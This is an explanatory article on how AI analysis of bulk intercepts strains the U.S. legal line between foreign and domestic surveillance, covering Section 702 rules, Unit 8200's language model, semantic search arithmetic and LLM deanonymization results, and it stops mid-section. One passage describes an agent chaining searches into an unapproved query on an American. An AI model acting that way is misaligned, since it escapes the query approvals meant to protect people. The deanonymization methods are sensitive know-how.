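# Whether AI Analysis of Bulk Intercepts Erases the Line Between Foreign and Domestic Surveillance

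## How the law separates foreign from domestic surveillance

Intelligence law in many democracies gives spy agencies more freedom to monitor foreigners abroad than people at home. An agency usually needs a judge to approve surveillance of a particular citizen, for stated reasons, before it can read that person's email. It can usually read the email of a foreigner abroad on its own judgment, or under general rules that a court reviews once a year. This division was easier to maintain when foreign and domestic messages travelled on separate wires. Today a note from Chicago to a relative in London can be stored in the same database as a diplomat's message to Paris. A language model (software that can translate, sort and summarise text) can process that whole database without anyone typing an American's name.

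Whether AI analysis of bulk intercepts erases the line between foreign and domestic surveillance depends on where the law draws it. Britain and Germany draw it in different places than the United States does. American law is convenient to examine because the U.S. government has published much of its surveillance rules.

### Why foreigners abroad get less protection

The law separates foreign from domestic surveillance partly because the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches and ordinarily requires the government to get a warrant, does not protect foreigners outside the United States. *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries*, a 2026 note in the *Texas Law Review*, explains that much of the later law is meant to protect Americans' privacy without giving foreigners the same protection. The legal term for those protected is "U.S. person", which covers citizens and lawful permanent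 residents, wherever they are, and certain U.S. companies and associations.

The rest of the reason is historical. In the 1970s a Senate inquiry, the Church Committee, found that the executive branch had for years spied on domestic groups without warrants because of their politics, when they posed no real security threat. The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) describes the *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978*, or FISA, as partly a reaction to those findings. Congress was worried about the government watching its own critics, a danger that intercepting a foreign ministry's cables did not raise.

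Executive Order 14086, which President Biden signed in 2022, extended many of the safeguards for U.S. persons to people from qualifying countries. But U.S. persons still have stronger legal protection than foreigners.

### Three facts and three regimes

Which U.S. rules apply depends on whether the target is a U.S. person, whether the target is in the United States, and whether the interception happens there. A target is the person or entity whose communications an agency sets out to collect. Who writes to the target does not affect which rules apply.

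Suppose the FBI suspects an engineer in Denver, a U.S. citizen, of passing designs to a foreign intelligence service, and wants to read an email from the engineer to a friend in Utah. Under traditional FISA, the government must show the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (the FISA Court) probable cause to believe that the engineer is an agent of a foreign power and is using, or about to use, the account in question. The court approves or refuses each target individually. The government would generally need the same approval to target a foreign student in Boston, because this protection covers anyone inside the country.

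The Brennan Center's *Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act* (2026) gives the example of a foreign journalist in London with sources in the British government. U.S. agencies could target the journalist, without suspecting the journalist of anything, simply because those sources might reveal something about U.S.-British relations. If the journalist uses an American email service, messages in that account fall under Section 702 of FISA, which covers foreigners abroad whose communications the government collects inside the United States. Under Section 702, the FISA Court approves categories of intelligence and sets of procedures for up to a year at a time, but does not rule on whether the journalist may be targeted.

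The court has no role when the interception also takes place abroad. For example, the National Security Agency (NSA), the main U.S. interception agency, might tap a cable outside the United States and copy a message from a port official in Lagos to a shipping agent in Marseille. Executive Order 12333, a presidential order that sets the basic rules for U.S. intelligence work, would govern that interception. The order also permits bulk collection, which means gathering communications in quantity without using search terms to limit the collection to particular targets.

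Section 702 is the newest of the three. By the early 2000s, foreigners abroad were sending messages through American companies, which brought those messages under a law designed for people in the United States. The Bush administration complained that getting a separate court order for each of these foreigners took "considerable resources" and left an "intelligence gap", and Congress passed Section 702 in response in 2008. Congress let it lapse in June 2026, but collection under its rules may continue until the court's last yearly approval expires, as McDaniel (2026) explained in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*.

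The law that governs an interception can depend on where it takes place, even when the sender's conduct and interest in privacy are the same. Suppose an email is in transit from Chicago to London. Copying it from a cable on U.S. soil is electronic surveillance under FISA because one end of the conversation is in the United States, so the government needs either an individual order or the Section 702 exception. If the NSA copies the same email from a cable on the British side while targeting the person in London, it does not meet FISA's definition, and the executive order applies instead.

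An American who moves to London remains a U.S. person, and Sections 703 and 704 require an individual court order before an agency can target an American abroad for foreign intelligence.

### One email from Chicago to London

A U.S. citizen in Chicago might email the journalist in London about a family wedding and mention in passing that her employer is joining a trade delegation.

Before the government can collect the Chicago woman's email, an NSA analyst must choose the journalist as a target and conclude that he is abroad and is not a U.S. person. If his nationality remains unclear, the agency presumes that he is a foreigner. The agency's targeting rules also require a "particularized" and fact-based assessment that he is likely to have, receive or pass on foreign intelligence (NSA, 2023). No one makes a comparable assessment of her. According to the intelligence agencies' own 2026 booklet,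 *Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act*, three trained analysts review every proposed target, and the Justice Department later reviews a record of every decision.

The next step is acquisition. The agency uses a selector, an identifier such as an email address or phone number, to specify which communications to collect, and the government compels the email provider to hand over the journalist's messages. (Agencies can also take messages directly from the cables that carry internet traffic, which they call upstream collection.) The statute bars the government from intentionally targeting anyone in the United States or any U.S. person anywhere. The government also may not deliberately collect a message when it knows that the sender and all the recipients are in the country, or messages that merely mention a target. None of these limits bars collecting the wedding email.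 One party is a lawful foreign target, so the agency collects the American's words along with his. Collecting a protected person's communications because the other party is a lawful target, or because the communications are in a bulk dataset, is called incidental collection, even when it is common and expected.

The stored email is unminimized, meaning that nobody has yet removed or masked the information about the American. Minimization rules govern how agencies keep, mask and share such information after collection. Congress required the rules to limit what agencies keep and spread about U.S. persons, but only as far as is "consistent with the need" for foreign intelligence. *Minimization Procedures Used by the National Security Agency* (2024) defines a "foreign communication" as any communication with at least one party outside the United States. The woman's email is therefore foreign,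 although an American wrote it at home. The NSA may keep it for five years after the yearly authorization for its collection expires, and longer in some circumstances, such as when it appears to be encrypted.

Even before the five-year limit, NSA staff must delete information about a U.S. person at the earliest practicable point at which they can identify it as clearly irrelevant to the purpose of the collection, or as containing no evidence of a crime. But nobody can judge an email irrelevant without examining it, so an unexamined email can stay in the database until the five years are up. The rule is stricter for wholly domestic messages collected by mistake, which staff must destroy promptly unless the agency's director makes a written exception. That duty also begins only once someone recognises that a message is wholly domestic.

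Machines then process the stored email, perhaps by decoding, labelling or grouping it. Under NSA rules since 2023, such processing does not count as a query.

A query uses one or more terms to retrieve information from stored intercepts. Before running a query, an analyst must have a foreign-intelligence purpose, choose terms that are not too broad, and record a justification based on facts. Extra rules apply when a term identifies a U.S. person. The agency must keep a record of the term, and at the NSA, lawyers and compliance staff must approve it before anyone uses it to search message contents. At the FBI, a supervisor or attorney must normally approve the query, and the person running it must write down the factual basis. Critics call U.S.-person queries backdoor searches because they retrieve Americans' messages without the warrant that collecting them directly would have required.

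All the extra rules apply if an analyst searches for the woman's own address. But a search for the journalist's address or the name of the trade delegation may bring up the same Chicago email without triggering the rules for U.S.-person queries, because those rules depend on the search term and not on whose message it retrieves. This is a reasonable design for a filing system that people search by name, since an analyst who wants to know about a particular American will usually have to enter something that identifies her. It fits less well with semantic search, which retrieves messages by similarity of meaning and needs no identifier.

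An analyst who opens the email has to decide whether it is foreign or domestic, whether it is to or from the target, and whether it contains foreign intelligence or evidence of a crime. The information about the wedding is neither, but the information about the trade delegation might be foreign intelligence, because the statutory definition includes information about a foreign power that relates to the conduct of U.S. foreign affairs. Information about a U.S. person must be "necessary" to that conduct, not just related to it. If the woman had been writing to her lawyer, separate rules on privileged communications would have applied.

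An analyst who writes a report normally masks the U.S. person's name, replacing it with "named U.S. person #1". The exceptions are fairly broad. The agency may reveal the name to a recipient who needs it for official duties if, for example, the identity is necessary to understand the intelligence, that person may be an agent of a foreign power, or the message appears to contain evidence of a crime and the recipient is in law enforcement.

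The NSA may also share the raw email, with the name still in it, without first writing a masked report. It may give the email to the CIA, the FBI or the National Counterterrorism Center if the receiving agency has identified the journalist as a target of interest. Each recipient then applies its own court-approved rules. The NSA may also show raw material to a foreign government for help with translation or technical analysis, provided that government uses it for nothing else.

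### What a rule about targets leaves out

The strictest checks come at the beginning and govern whom the agency may target, in this case the journalist. But targeting him also brings in the communications of everyone who contacts him, including relatives, colleagues and people who misdialled. McDaniel put the number of foreigners under Section 702 collection at hundreds of thousands a year. As an illustration, if one in ten of them corresponded with a single American, and each with a different one, the databases would hold the messages of tens of thousands of Americans. No one can supply the real figure, because the agencies admit that they have been "unable to devise an accurate, repeatable, and meaningful estimate" of how often they collect Americans' communications.

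The government can fairly reply that every target must have some connection with foreign intelligence, so the collected messages lean towards foreign affairs, and a search for an American can find only communications between that American and a target, or material a target possessed. The FISA Court relied on similar reasoning in 2024 when it upheld searches for Americans. *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries* adds that such a search reveals much less about a person's life than a search of a phone would. That seems right for most people, though it is less reassuring for someone whose work or family is abroad. The argument also bears more on how much the agencies hold about each American than on how many Americans are in the database.

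Section 702 prohibits reverse targeting, which means targeting someone abroad when the real aim is to get at a "particular, known person" who the government has reason to think is in the United States. An agency interested in the woman in Chicago, for example, may not name the journalist as its target so that it can collect his account and read her half of the correspondence. The ban protects anyone in the country, citizen or not, and the government must certify to the FISA Court each year that it is complying.

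The ban on reverse targeting concerns only the purpose of the acquisition, so it does not cover an analyst who collects the journalist's email for honest reasons and becomes curious about the woman six months later. The rules on queries have to deal with that case. The ban also applies only when the real target is a particular, known person. It is therefore not reverse targeting when a language model reads through a lawful collection and picks out an American whom no one had in mind when the collection took place. The Brennan Center considers the ban and the minimization rules to have failed already, because the agencies share Americans' messages among themselves, keep them for at least five years and search them, all of which can be done without AI.

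### Four answers and three tests

People disagree about how language models affect this arrangement. The starkest view is that AI erases the line, because an agency's choice of target hardly matters once software can read everyone's messages in the database. *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries* argues nearly the opposite, that the line holds as long as a human must make the query, since information that stays inside an automated system intrudes on no one. If the Brennan Center is right about the older abuses, agencies were already crossing the line, and AI changes only the scale. AI might also enforce the line better than people do. The NSA already combines machine learning with human review when it audits queries, according to *Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act*, and software that spotted an irrelevant American email on arrival could delete it years before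 an analyst reviewed it.

Three tests help to decide between these answers, whatever the system or the country.

Under the older methods, a rule still applies when a person or a program reads or uses a message from the woman in Chicago, who is a protected person. The rule is much stronger if someone searches for her by name than if her email turns up in a search for something else.

Section 702 sets no maximum on the number of Americans its surveillance may affect. Any practical limit came mostly from labour, since agencies have only so many analysts to open each message, translate it if necessary and decide whether it matters. Because no law set that limit, automation can remove it without breaking any rule.

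The Justice Department reviews every targeting decision and every U.S.-person query, and the FISA Court and Congress receive reports of violations. The Brennan Center objects that neither the court nor Congress conducts its own audits, so both depend on the executive branch to report its own violations. The objection is strongest for the FBI, which is part of the Justice Department. An auditor can examine a query's recorded justification and, if the term identified an American, the term itself, but an automated step that does not count as a query need not leave either record.

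## How language models sort intercepts: the case of Israel's Unit 8200

Unit 8200 does for the Israeli army roughly what the NSA does for the United States. In March 2025, +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians*, a joint investigation with the news site Local Call and the Guardian, revealed that the unit was training a large language model on millions of Arabic conversations it had intercepted from Palestinians in the occupied territories. Three Israeli security sources confirmed that the project existed, and the article gives an unusually detailed public account of it.

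### A model trained on private calls

Chaked Roger Joseph Sayedoff, an intelligence officer who presented himself as the project's lead, described its origins in a 2024 lecture in Tel Aviv. When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, the army set up a team to explore uses for the technology. OpenAI refused to give Unit 8200 direct access to its model or let the unit build it into an offline system. The models then available also handled only standard Arabic, the language of newspapers and official letters, whereas Palestinians speak dialect on the phone. Very little spoken Arabic exists as text on the internet, but Unit 8200 had an enormous amount in its intercepts.

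Sayedoff said the team set out to collect "all the data the State of Israel has ever had in Arabic". A single source put the training data at 100 billion words, equivalent to about eleven million hours of speech at 150 words a minute. Surveillance of Palestinians supplied only part of the data. After the Gaza war began in October 2023, reservists from technology companies brought expertise in language models that the unit had lacked.

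According to the sources, the model's main benefit would be answering questions about particular people. Ori Goshen is co-chief executive of AI21 Labs, an Israeli AI company whose employees worked on the project during reserve duty. He said an officer could ask such a tool whether two people had ever met. The model was still in training in the second half of 2024, and +972 Magazine could not establish whether the army had started using it.

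The known effects on Palestinians come from smaller language models that Unit 8200 already had in service. These models transcribe calls, translate them into Hebrew and classify them. Two sources said that the army uses them to find Palestinians who express anger at the occupation or a desire to attack soldiers or settlers. Another described a model that searches for words indicating "troublemaking". Commanders who don't know Arabic can read the translated intercepts and choose people to arrest without waiting for the unit's linguists. Intelligence sources said that arrests had become much more frequent as a result, but they spoke anonymously and gave no totals to check the claim against.

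Training models on intercepts would give an agency a reason to keep messages that have no intelligence value, a problem that American rules do not obviously cover. A security source said that a call in which someone tells a friend to come outside is of no interest as intelligence but is "gold" for training. U.S. minimization rules require staff to delete an American's information once it is clearly irrelevant, but deleting a message after training would not remove what the model had learned from it. Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance*, a 2026 essay, urges Congress to make U.S. agencies disclose how they train the models they use.

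Nobody from the unit has spoken on the record about the errors the model might make. Goshen, who comes closest to speaking for its makers, warned that such models often give answers that make no sense. Zach Campbell of Human Rights Watch called them "guessing machines" whose guesses could incriminate people. The Israeli intelligence sources worried less about the model's accuracy than about how many people it could flag. In the West Bank the army can hold someone for six months at a time without charge, on undisclosed evidence, and several sources said that a vague suspicion is often enough. A tool that finds something suspicious about many more people could therefore lead to many more detentions, even if it never misquoted anyone.

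The army did not answer specific questions. Its spokesperson said only that any use of technological tools goes through "a rigorous process led by professionals" to make the intelligence as accurate as possible. An earlier investigation by +972 Magazine and Local Call gives some reason to doubt this. It found that the army used a program called Lavender to mark tens of thousands of Palestinians for possible bombing, knowing that it was wrong about 10% of the time, and sources described the human check as a "rubber stamp".

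In September 2025 Microsoft ended the unit's access to some services, including storage, according to a Guardian article republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (2025). Sources said Microsoft had told Israeli officials that the unit had broken the company's terms of service by keeping a vast store of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, its cloud platform. The decision concerned the recordings and did not determine what happened to the language model.

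Unit 8200 shows what an agency can build from bulk intercepts with almost no restrictions, but it is a poor guide to how American law would perform. Palestinians in the West Bank live under Israeli military rule without Israeli citizenship, and +972 Magazine describes no group among them whose calls are protected the way a U.S. person's email is. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that the army's digital tools in Gaza apparently rely on continuous surveillance of every Palestinian resident. The closest parallel to the American problem is the position of Arab citizens of Israel. Many have relatives in the West Bank, so the unit's data probably includes some of their calls.

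### From a phone call to a ranked list

Intelligence agencies do not publish the designs of their search systems, but the techniques are ordinary ones that commercial search engines also use.

A keyword search works like the index at the back of a book. As *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries* explains, the software keeps a list, for each term, of every document that contains it. Someone who types "protest" gets the documents on that term's list. The search misses a message that reads "bring the banners to the fountain at six" because the message doesn't contain the word "protest".

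Semantic search works on text, so a phone call must first be transcribed and, if necessary, translated. Any mistake at this stage, such as a wrongly transcribed name, carries through to every later step.

An embedding model then converts each message into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Developers train the model so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The software does this once for every message and stores the vectors. When an analyst types a question, the software converts it into a vector too and compares that vector with the stored ones.

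The usual measure for the comparison is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. For a question q and a message m:

cos(q, m) = (q₁m₁ + q₂m₂ + … + qₙmₙ) / (|q| × |m|)

The top line multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. |q| and |m| are the lengths of the vectors, and a vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. A score near 1 means the texts are close in meaning, and a score near 0 means they have little to do with each other.

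Two numbers per vector are enough to show the calculation. Suppose "who is organising the protest?" becomes (4, 3), the message about the banners becomes (3, 4), and a message about a dental appointment becomes (−3, 4). All three vectors have length 5. The banners message scores (12 + 12) / 25, or 0.96, although it shares no important word with the question. The dental appointment message scores (−12 + 12) / 25, or 0.

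The software ranks the messages by score and keeps the highest. These scores are good for narrowing a large pool but less good for identifying the single best match. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson et al., 2026) used the same method to match anonymous online accounts belonging to the same person. Among 10,000 candidates, the right one was in the top 15 about 80% of the time, but the top-scoring candidate was often wrong. So a language model then compared the shortlisted candidates in detail and chose one.

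A language model can also summarise the shortlisted messages and write an answer to the analyst's question. This saves the most time but makes errors harder to spot, because the analyst may never see the original words. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), an article in the CIA's in-house journal, warns that AI-written assessments sound authoritative and that analysts may give them too much weight. Developers can make a model cite the messages it drew on, but the citations help only if someone checks them.

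An agent, a language model that uses tools repeatedly without waiting for instructions, can take the search further. It might start with the protest question, find the message about the fountain, search for other messages that mention the fountain, and then search for the phone number of whoever sent the first message. If that number belongs to an American, the agent has written a U.S.-person query that no analyst thought of. Just Security notes that models can already generate and refine their own search terms. Whether the law allows such a query depends on how the FISA Court treats automated steps.

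### One question put to ten million messages

This example is invented, but the same arithmetic applies to any store of intercepts. An agency holds 10 million messages, and 2% of them, or 200,000, involve Americans. An analyst with a proper foreign-intelligence purpose wants to know about a protest outside a U.S. embassy.

If the analyst searches for the email address of an American suspected of organising the protest, the system logs one U.S.-person term and the extra rules apply. If the analyst instead asks "who is organising the protest?", a question that Just Security uses to make the same point, the software scores all 10 million messages, including the 200,000 that involve Americans, and returns some that are from Americans. The system logs the question but no U.S.-person term, because the question doesn't name anybody.

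A keyword search for "protest" would have left the same gap in the log, but the analyst would have had to guess the organisers' words in every relevant language and then read through a lot of irrelevant material. Semantic search removes most of that work. Reading all 10 million messages at one minute each would take one analyst about 83 working years.

The results will also be mostly wrong. Suppose 100 of the 10 million messages are about organising the protest. If the software finds 90% of them and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the rest, the analyst gets 90 relevant messages and about 10,000 irrelevant ones, so fewer than one flagged message in a hundred is relevant. If the software makes mistakes about Americans as often as about everyone else, about 200 of the false alarms involve Americans.

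The general formula for the share of flagged messages that are relevant, known as precision, is:

precision = (π × T) / (π × T + (1 − π) × F)

Here π is the share of all messages that are relevant, T is the share of relevant messages that the software finds, and F is the share of irrelevant messages that it wrongly flags. In the example π is one in 100,000, so even with a tiny F, false alarms far outnumber the relevant messages found. For half of the flagged messages to be relevant, the software could wrongly flag only about one in every 111,000 irrelevant ones.

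An analyst could avoid reading 10,000 false alarms by reading only the 100 highest-ranked messages, or the agency could have a more capable model check everything the first one flagged. If the second model kept 90% of the relevant messages and threw out 99% of the others, the analyst would receive 81 relevant messages and about 100 irrelevant ones, about two of which would involve Americans. That would be a gain for privacy if what matters is how many Americans' messages a person reads, but the software would still have scored all 200,000 of them.

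The agency could also raise the score that a message needs before the software flags it. The software would then miss more of its targets, but a larger share of its flags would be correct. Lermen and colleagues used a version of the same formula, with an extra term for cases in which the software picks the wrong person even though the right one is among the candidates. Even when only one search in 10,000 had a true match to find, their system could still identify at least 9% of the people who could be matched, and nine out of ten of its guesses were right.

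An agency looking for an attacker may well prefer the looser setting, because a missed threat can lead to deaths while a false alarm mostly wastes an analyst's time. Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* observes that an analyst may also expect more blame for ignoring a correct warning than for following up a false one. But a false alarm could put the person flagged on a watchlist or lead to a visit from the police.

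### Identifying people from what they write

Semantic search finds messages about a subject. Language models can also work out who wrote a text that has no name, address or phone number attached.

In one experiment, Lermen and colleagues studied 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. The researchers removed names, links and other direct identifiers and gave an AI agent a summary of what each user had written. The agent, which could search the web, correctly named 226 of the users and gave the wrong name for 25. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars.

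In a larger test, the researchers worked in the other direction, starting with 987 LinkedIn profiles and looking for the matching accounts among about 89,000 Hacker News users. When tuned so that 99% of its guesses were right, the system found 45% of the matches. Comparing vectors alone found 4%, and an older method based on lists of traits such as employers and cities found 0.1%. So most of the improvement came from having a language model reason about the shortlist.

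The success rate falls slowly as the pool grows. When set so that 90% of its guesses were right, the system found 68% of matches among 1,000 candidates and 55% among 89,000. The researchers extended that trend in a straight line and estimated that the system would find about 27% among 100 million. No one has tested it at that size, and a projection that far beyond the data could easily be wrong.

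People who had publicly linked their accounts were probably easier to identify than people who were trying to hide. The system also did much worse when it had less information. In a test that matched users across film forums on the social network Reddit by the films they discussed, it found only 3% of those who had mentioned a single film in both places, against 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more. Lermen and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which the best models did poorly at identifying people in anonymised court decisions.

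No public experiment has used intercepted messages. Private messages probably contain more personal detail than forum posts, but many are short, and machine transcription and translation would garble some of them. An agency usually knows which account or phone a message came from, so re-identification would matter more when someone has switched to a new phone or an intelligence report has masked an American's name.

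Skilled investigators could already do this kind of work. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that the models use the same clues a person would notice, but the models do the work for a few dollars. Until recently, most people stayed anonymous because identifying them took hours of an investigator's time.

### What American and British agencies have confirmed

U.S. officials have confirmed that intelligence analysts use generative AI on a large scale, but not that a language model sorts raw intercepts. Timothy Haugh, then the NSA's director, came fairly close to confirming this in July 2024. Defense One's *More than 7,000 NSA analysts are using generative AI tools, director says* (2024) quotes Haugh as saying that pilot tools served "intelligence, cybersecurity, and business workflows". Intelligence work at the NSA could equally mean searching intercepts or drafting reports.

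Haugh's predecessor, Paul Nakasone, had said a year earlier that the agency used AI "primarily within our signals intelligence mission", according to Defense One's *NSA ‘recently completed’ AI strategic study, director says* (2023). But "AI" also covers older tools, such as software that recognises speech or sorts messages by language, so the remark is weak evidence that the agency was using language models.

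In September 2026 David Imbordino, the head of the NSA's cybersecurity directorate, said the agency was looking at how AI could help it "triage so much more" of the data it collects. That data includes intercepted foreign communications, according to Defense One's *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* (2026). Evaluating scattered pieces of information can currently take days or weeks, and Imbordino expected that analysts would soon use AI to do it much faster. The previous month the agency's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, had said that it wanted access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, 2026).

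The CIA has said more about its use of AI, though much of its work involves human sources. Its deputy director, Michael Ellis, said in April 2026 that the agency had more than 300 AI projects in 2025 and had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. No human took part in writing it, according to Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026). Ellis also promised AI "coworkers" that would sort material and flag trends for analysts to review, and he expected officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). None of this establishes whether the CIA's tools process intercepts. An earlier director, William Burns, wrote that analysts need models that can digest huge amounts of "open-source and clandestinely acquired information" (quoted in Fortune, 2024).

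The claim that language models already process U.S. intercepts is therefore an inference. *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries* draws it from heavily redacted FISA Court opinions, which describe a CIA system that processes Section 702 data as it arrives and returns results only when an analyst submits a query. A semantic search engine works this way, and the technology is now so common that it would be surprising if the agencies had ignored it. But older software that labels incoming messages would also fit this description.

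Less is public about Britain. In 2023 the chief data scientist at GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA, saw language models mainly as "basic productivity assistants" for repetitive tasks, the technology site The Stack reported. By 2025 British agencies were developing their own models, according to +972 Magazine. Former British and American security officials told the magazine that Israel was taking greater risks than their own countries were in using AI to analyse intelligence.

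### Rules, limits and records

+972 Magazine's reporting shows little protection for Palestinian callers under any of the three tests. It describes no rule that protects a call when software processes it or when a commander reads the translation, no limit on how many people the tools may cover, and no outside body that checks how the army uses them.

An American whose message turned up in the hypothetical protest search would have more protection, because the ordinary rules on queries and minimization would still apply. But the search would not need the extra approval required for U.S.-person terms, and no law would limit how many Americans' messages the software could score. An auditor could read the logged question and its justification, but could not tell that about 200 of the false alarms involved Americans unless the agency had also kept the results.

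## How foreign targeting gathers Americans' messages: from the 2011 ruling to the 2025 drug-trafficking programme

The 2% share of stored messages involving Americans in the protest example was an assumption. The closest thing to a measurement of the true share comes from 2011, when the NSA had its staff read a sample of intercepts by hand in response to questions from the FISA Court.

### Bundles of messages

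The court had approved Section 702 collection since 2008 on the understanding that the NSA's upstream equipment, which copies traffic from internet cables, picked out individual messages. On May 2, 2011, the government told the court that the equipment copied whole "transactions", sets of data packets that a computer receives and displays together. A person who opens a webmail inbox, for example, may receive a dozen emails in one transaction. If one of them contained a target's address, the NSA could collect all twelve. Its equipment could not separate them, and the government told the court that deleting the domestic messages afterwards would destabilise the data, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, a database of court cases.

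Unlike the woman in Chicago, who had written to the journalist in London, the other people whose messages were in a bundle might never have heard of the target.

The NSA drew a random sample of 50,440 from the 13.25 million upstream transactions it collected in the first half of 2011. About 90% of the sampled transactions contained a single message each, and the other 5,081 were bundles of several messages. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Memorandum Opinion* of October 2011 reports that 10 of those bundles held at least one wholly domestic message, one whose sender and recipients were all in the United States. Extrapolated to a full year of collection, this amounts to between 2,000 and 10,000 such bundles.

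The NSA had not looked for domestic messages among the single ones. It told the court only that they should be no more common there than in the bundles, so the court applied the same rate:

10 / 5,081 ≈ 0.197%

0.197% × 11,925,000 single messages ≈ 23,000 in six months

That makes 46,000 a year. Adding the bundles gives the total of up to 56,000 that The Japan Times (2013) reported when the government declassified the opinion.

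The total is rough because most of it rests on ten bundles and on the assumption that single messages were domestic as often as bundles were. For another 224 bundles, NSA staff could not work out who was using the account or where that person was, even after reading every message in them. The government asked the court to presume that none of these contained domestic messages, but the court declined.

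Bundles also brought in Americans' correspondence with people abroad who were not targets. In at least 1.3 million bundles a year, the account's user was a non-target abroad. The court reasoned that if just 1% of those bundles held one message involving an American or someone in the United States, the NSA would be collecting more than 10,000 extra such messages. It estimated that the NSA collected tens of thousands of messages a year from protected people with little or no relationship to a target, in addition to the domestic messages.

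None of this measures the ordinary case, in which an American writes to a target. Upstream collection supplied about 9% of the more than 250 million internet communications that the NSA acquired each year under Section 702. The rest, which the sample did not cover, came from email and other internet companies.

### Legal because the equipment could not tell

The government argued that it had not broken the ban on knowingly collecting domestic messages, because a failure of its filters had let them in by accident. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court rejected this argument because the equipment was working as designed and the NSA knew, after the hand count, that it would collect tens of thousands of domestic messages every year.

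The court approved the targeting rules anyway. When the equipment copied a message, it could not detect whether the message was domestic, so the NSA did not "know" it was domestic in the sense the statute required. In the court's view, the agency had "circumvented the spirit" of the law while complying with its words.

The government proposed to leave the bundles in its databases for up to five years, with a banner on analysts' screens directing them to guidance on handling them. The court held that these rules for keeping messages fell short of both the statute and the Fourth Amendment, and gave the government 30 days to correct the problem or stop.

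In November 2011 the court accepted three changes. The NSA would separate the types of bundle most likely to contain Americans' messages, so that only specially trained analysts could open them. Analysts would have to mark and check material from bundles before using it. If a message in a bundle was unrelated to a target and came from an identifiable American, they could use it only against an imminent threat to someone's life. The NSA would also normally delete upstream internet data after two years instead of five. Lawfare, a national security law site, described the original fault as a tendency to keep information indiscriminately instead of identifying and separating what was irrelevant.

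### Messages that merely mention a target

Many of the estimated 46,000 domestic messages came from what the NSA called "about" collection. Upstream equipment searched for a target's selector anywhere in a message, so it also collected emails in which other people mentioned the target's address. The NSA could collect an email between two colleagues in Ohio that mentioned the address of the journalist in London if it passed through a foreign server or a monitored international link, even if neither colleague had been in touch with a target.

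The NSA stopped this practice in 2017, after admitting that analysts had broken a ban on searching upstream data for Americans. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2017) addresses the amended rules that the government submitted on March 30 of that year. Congress at first left the agency a way to resume the practice, but banned it by statute in 2024.

The ban limits what the NSA may collect, whereas most of the other safeguards for Americans limit what it may do with the data afterwards. Upstream collection remained large despite the ban. The sample implied about 26.5 million transactions a year in 2011. By 2021 the figure was 85.3 million, according to a 2023 report by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency that reviews counterterrorism programmes. *Testimony of Elizabeth Goitein* (2026), a statement to the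 Senate Judiciary Committee on behalf of the Brennan Center, cites that figure and adds that the filters still let some domestic messages through. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) kept a rule that the NSA may not give raw upstream internet data to the FBI, the CIA or the National Counterterrorism Center unless the court has first reviewed new procedures for it.

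### Almost 350,000 targets and no count of Americans

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates U.S. intelligence agencies, publishes an annual estimate of the number of Section 702 targets. The estimate rose from 89,138 in 2013 to 129,080 in 2017, according to Goitein and HSToday's *ODNI Releases Annual Transparency Report on Use of National Security Authorities*. ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) gives 291,824 for 2024 and 349,823 for 2025, a 20% increase.

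The government has released no annual total of messages collected since the 2011 figure of 250 million. Goitein infers from the growth in targets that the total is now probably close to a billion a year, with several billion messages in storage, and that millions of these involve Americans. She assumes that each target brings in about as many messages as before, which nobody outside the agencies can check. But her conclusion that millions of messages involve Americans depends little on that assumption. If only one message in a hundred involved an American, even the 2011 volume would have included 2.5 million a year.

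Senators Ron Wyden and Mark Udall asked for a rough official figure in 2012. The inspector general for the intelligence agencies replied that, according to the NSA's inspector general, an estimate would divert resources from the agency's mission and the review itself would violate Americans' privacy. The agencies have also objected that they often cannot tell who is an American, since an email address does not reveal its owner's citizenship.

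In its 2014 report, the oversight board recommended that the NSA publish partial counts that didn't depend on knowing anyone's citizenship, such as how many intercepted phone calls had one caller in the United States and how many upstream internet messages began or ended there. The agencies have published neither. By 2023 the board could give a total for upstream transactions, but there was still no figure for how many involved Americans.

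The agencies' objections have some force. In 2011 the NSA could not classify 224 of the bundles in its sample, more than 4%, and staff had to read private messages to classify the rest. But the court found the estimate useful despite its wide range. An inspector could take a new sample, keep the results away from intelligence analysts and delete the messages afterwards.

Language models weaken the objection about privacy. Software could label a random sample without a person reading most of it, and its mistakes would not spoil the total as long as someone had measured how often it made them. Using T for the share of Americans' messages that the software correctly labels, and F for the share of other messages that it wrongly labels as American, the true share is:

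(share labelled American − F) / (T − F)

Suppose the software labels 12% of the sample as American, with T at 90% and F at 5%. The true share would be (0.12 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), or about 8%. People would still have to check a few thousand messages to measure T and F, and some would remain unclassifiable. *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries* argues that information that stays inside a machine intrudes on no one. An agency that accepted this argument would find it hard to object to the automated part of the count on privacy grounds.

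### The drug-trafficking certification

Each broad category of intelligence under Section 702 has its own certification, which the government submits to the court for approval each year. Until 2025 there were three, covering foreign governments and related entities, terrorism, and weapons of mass destruction. In April 2024 Congress added international drug trafficking to FISA's definition of foreign intelligence, and the government then asked the court to approve a fourth, Certification D.

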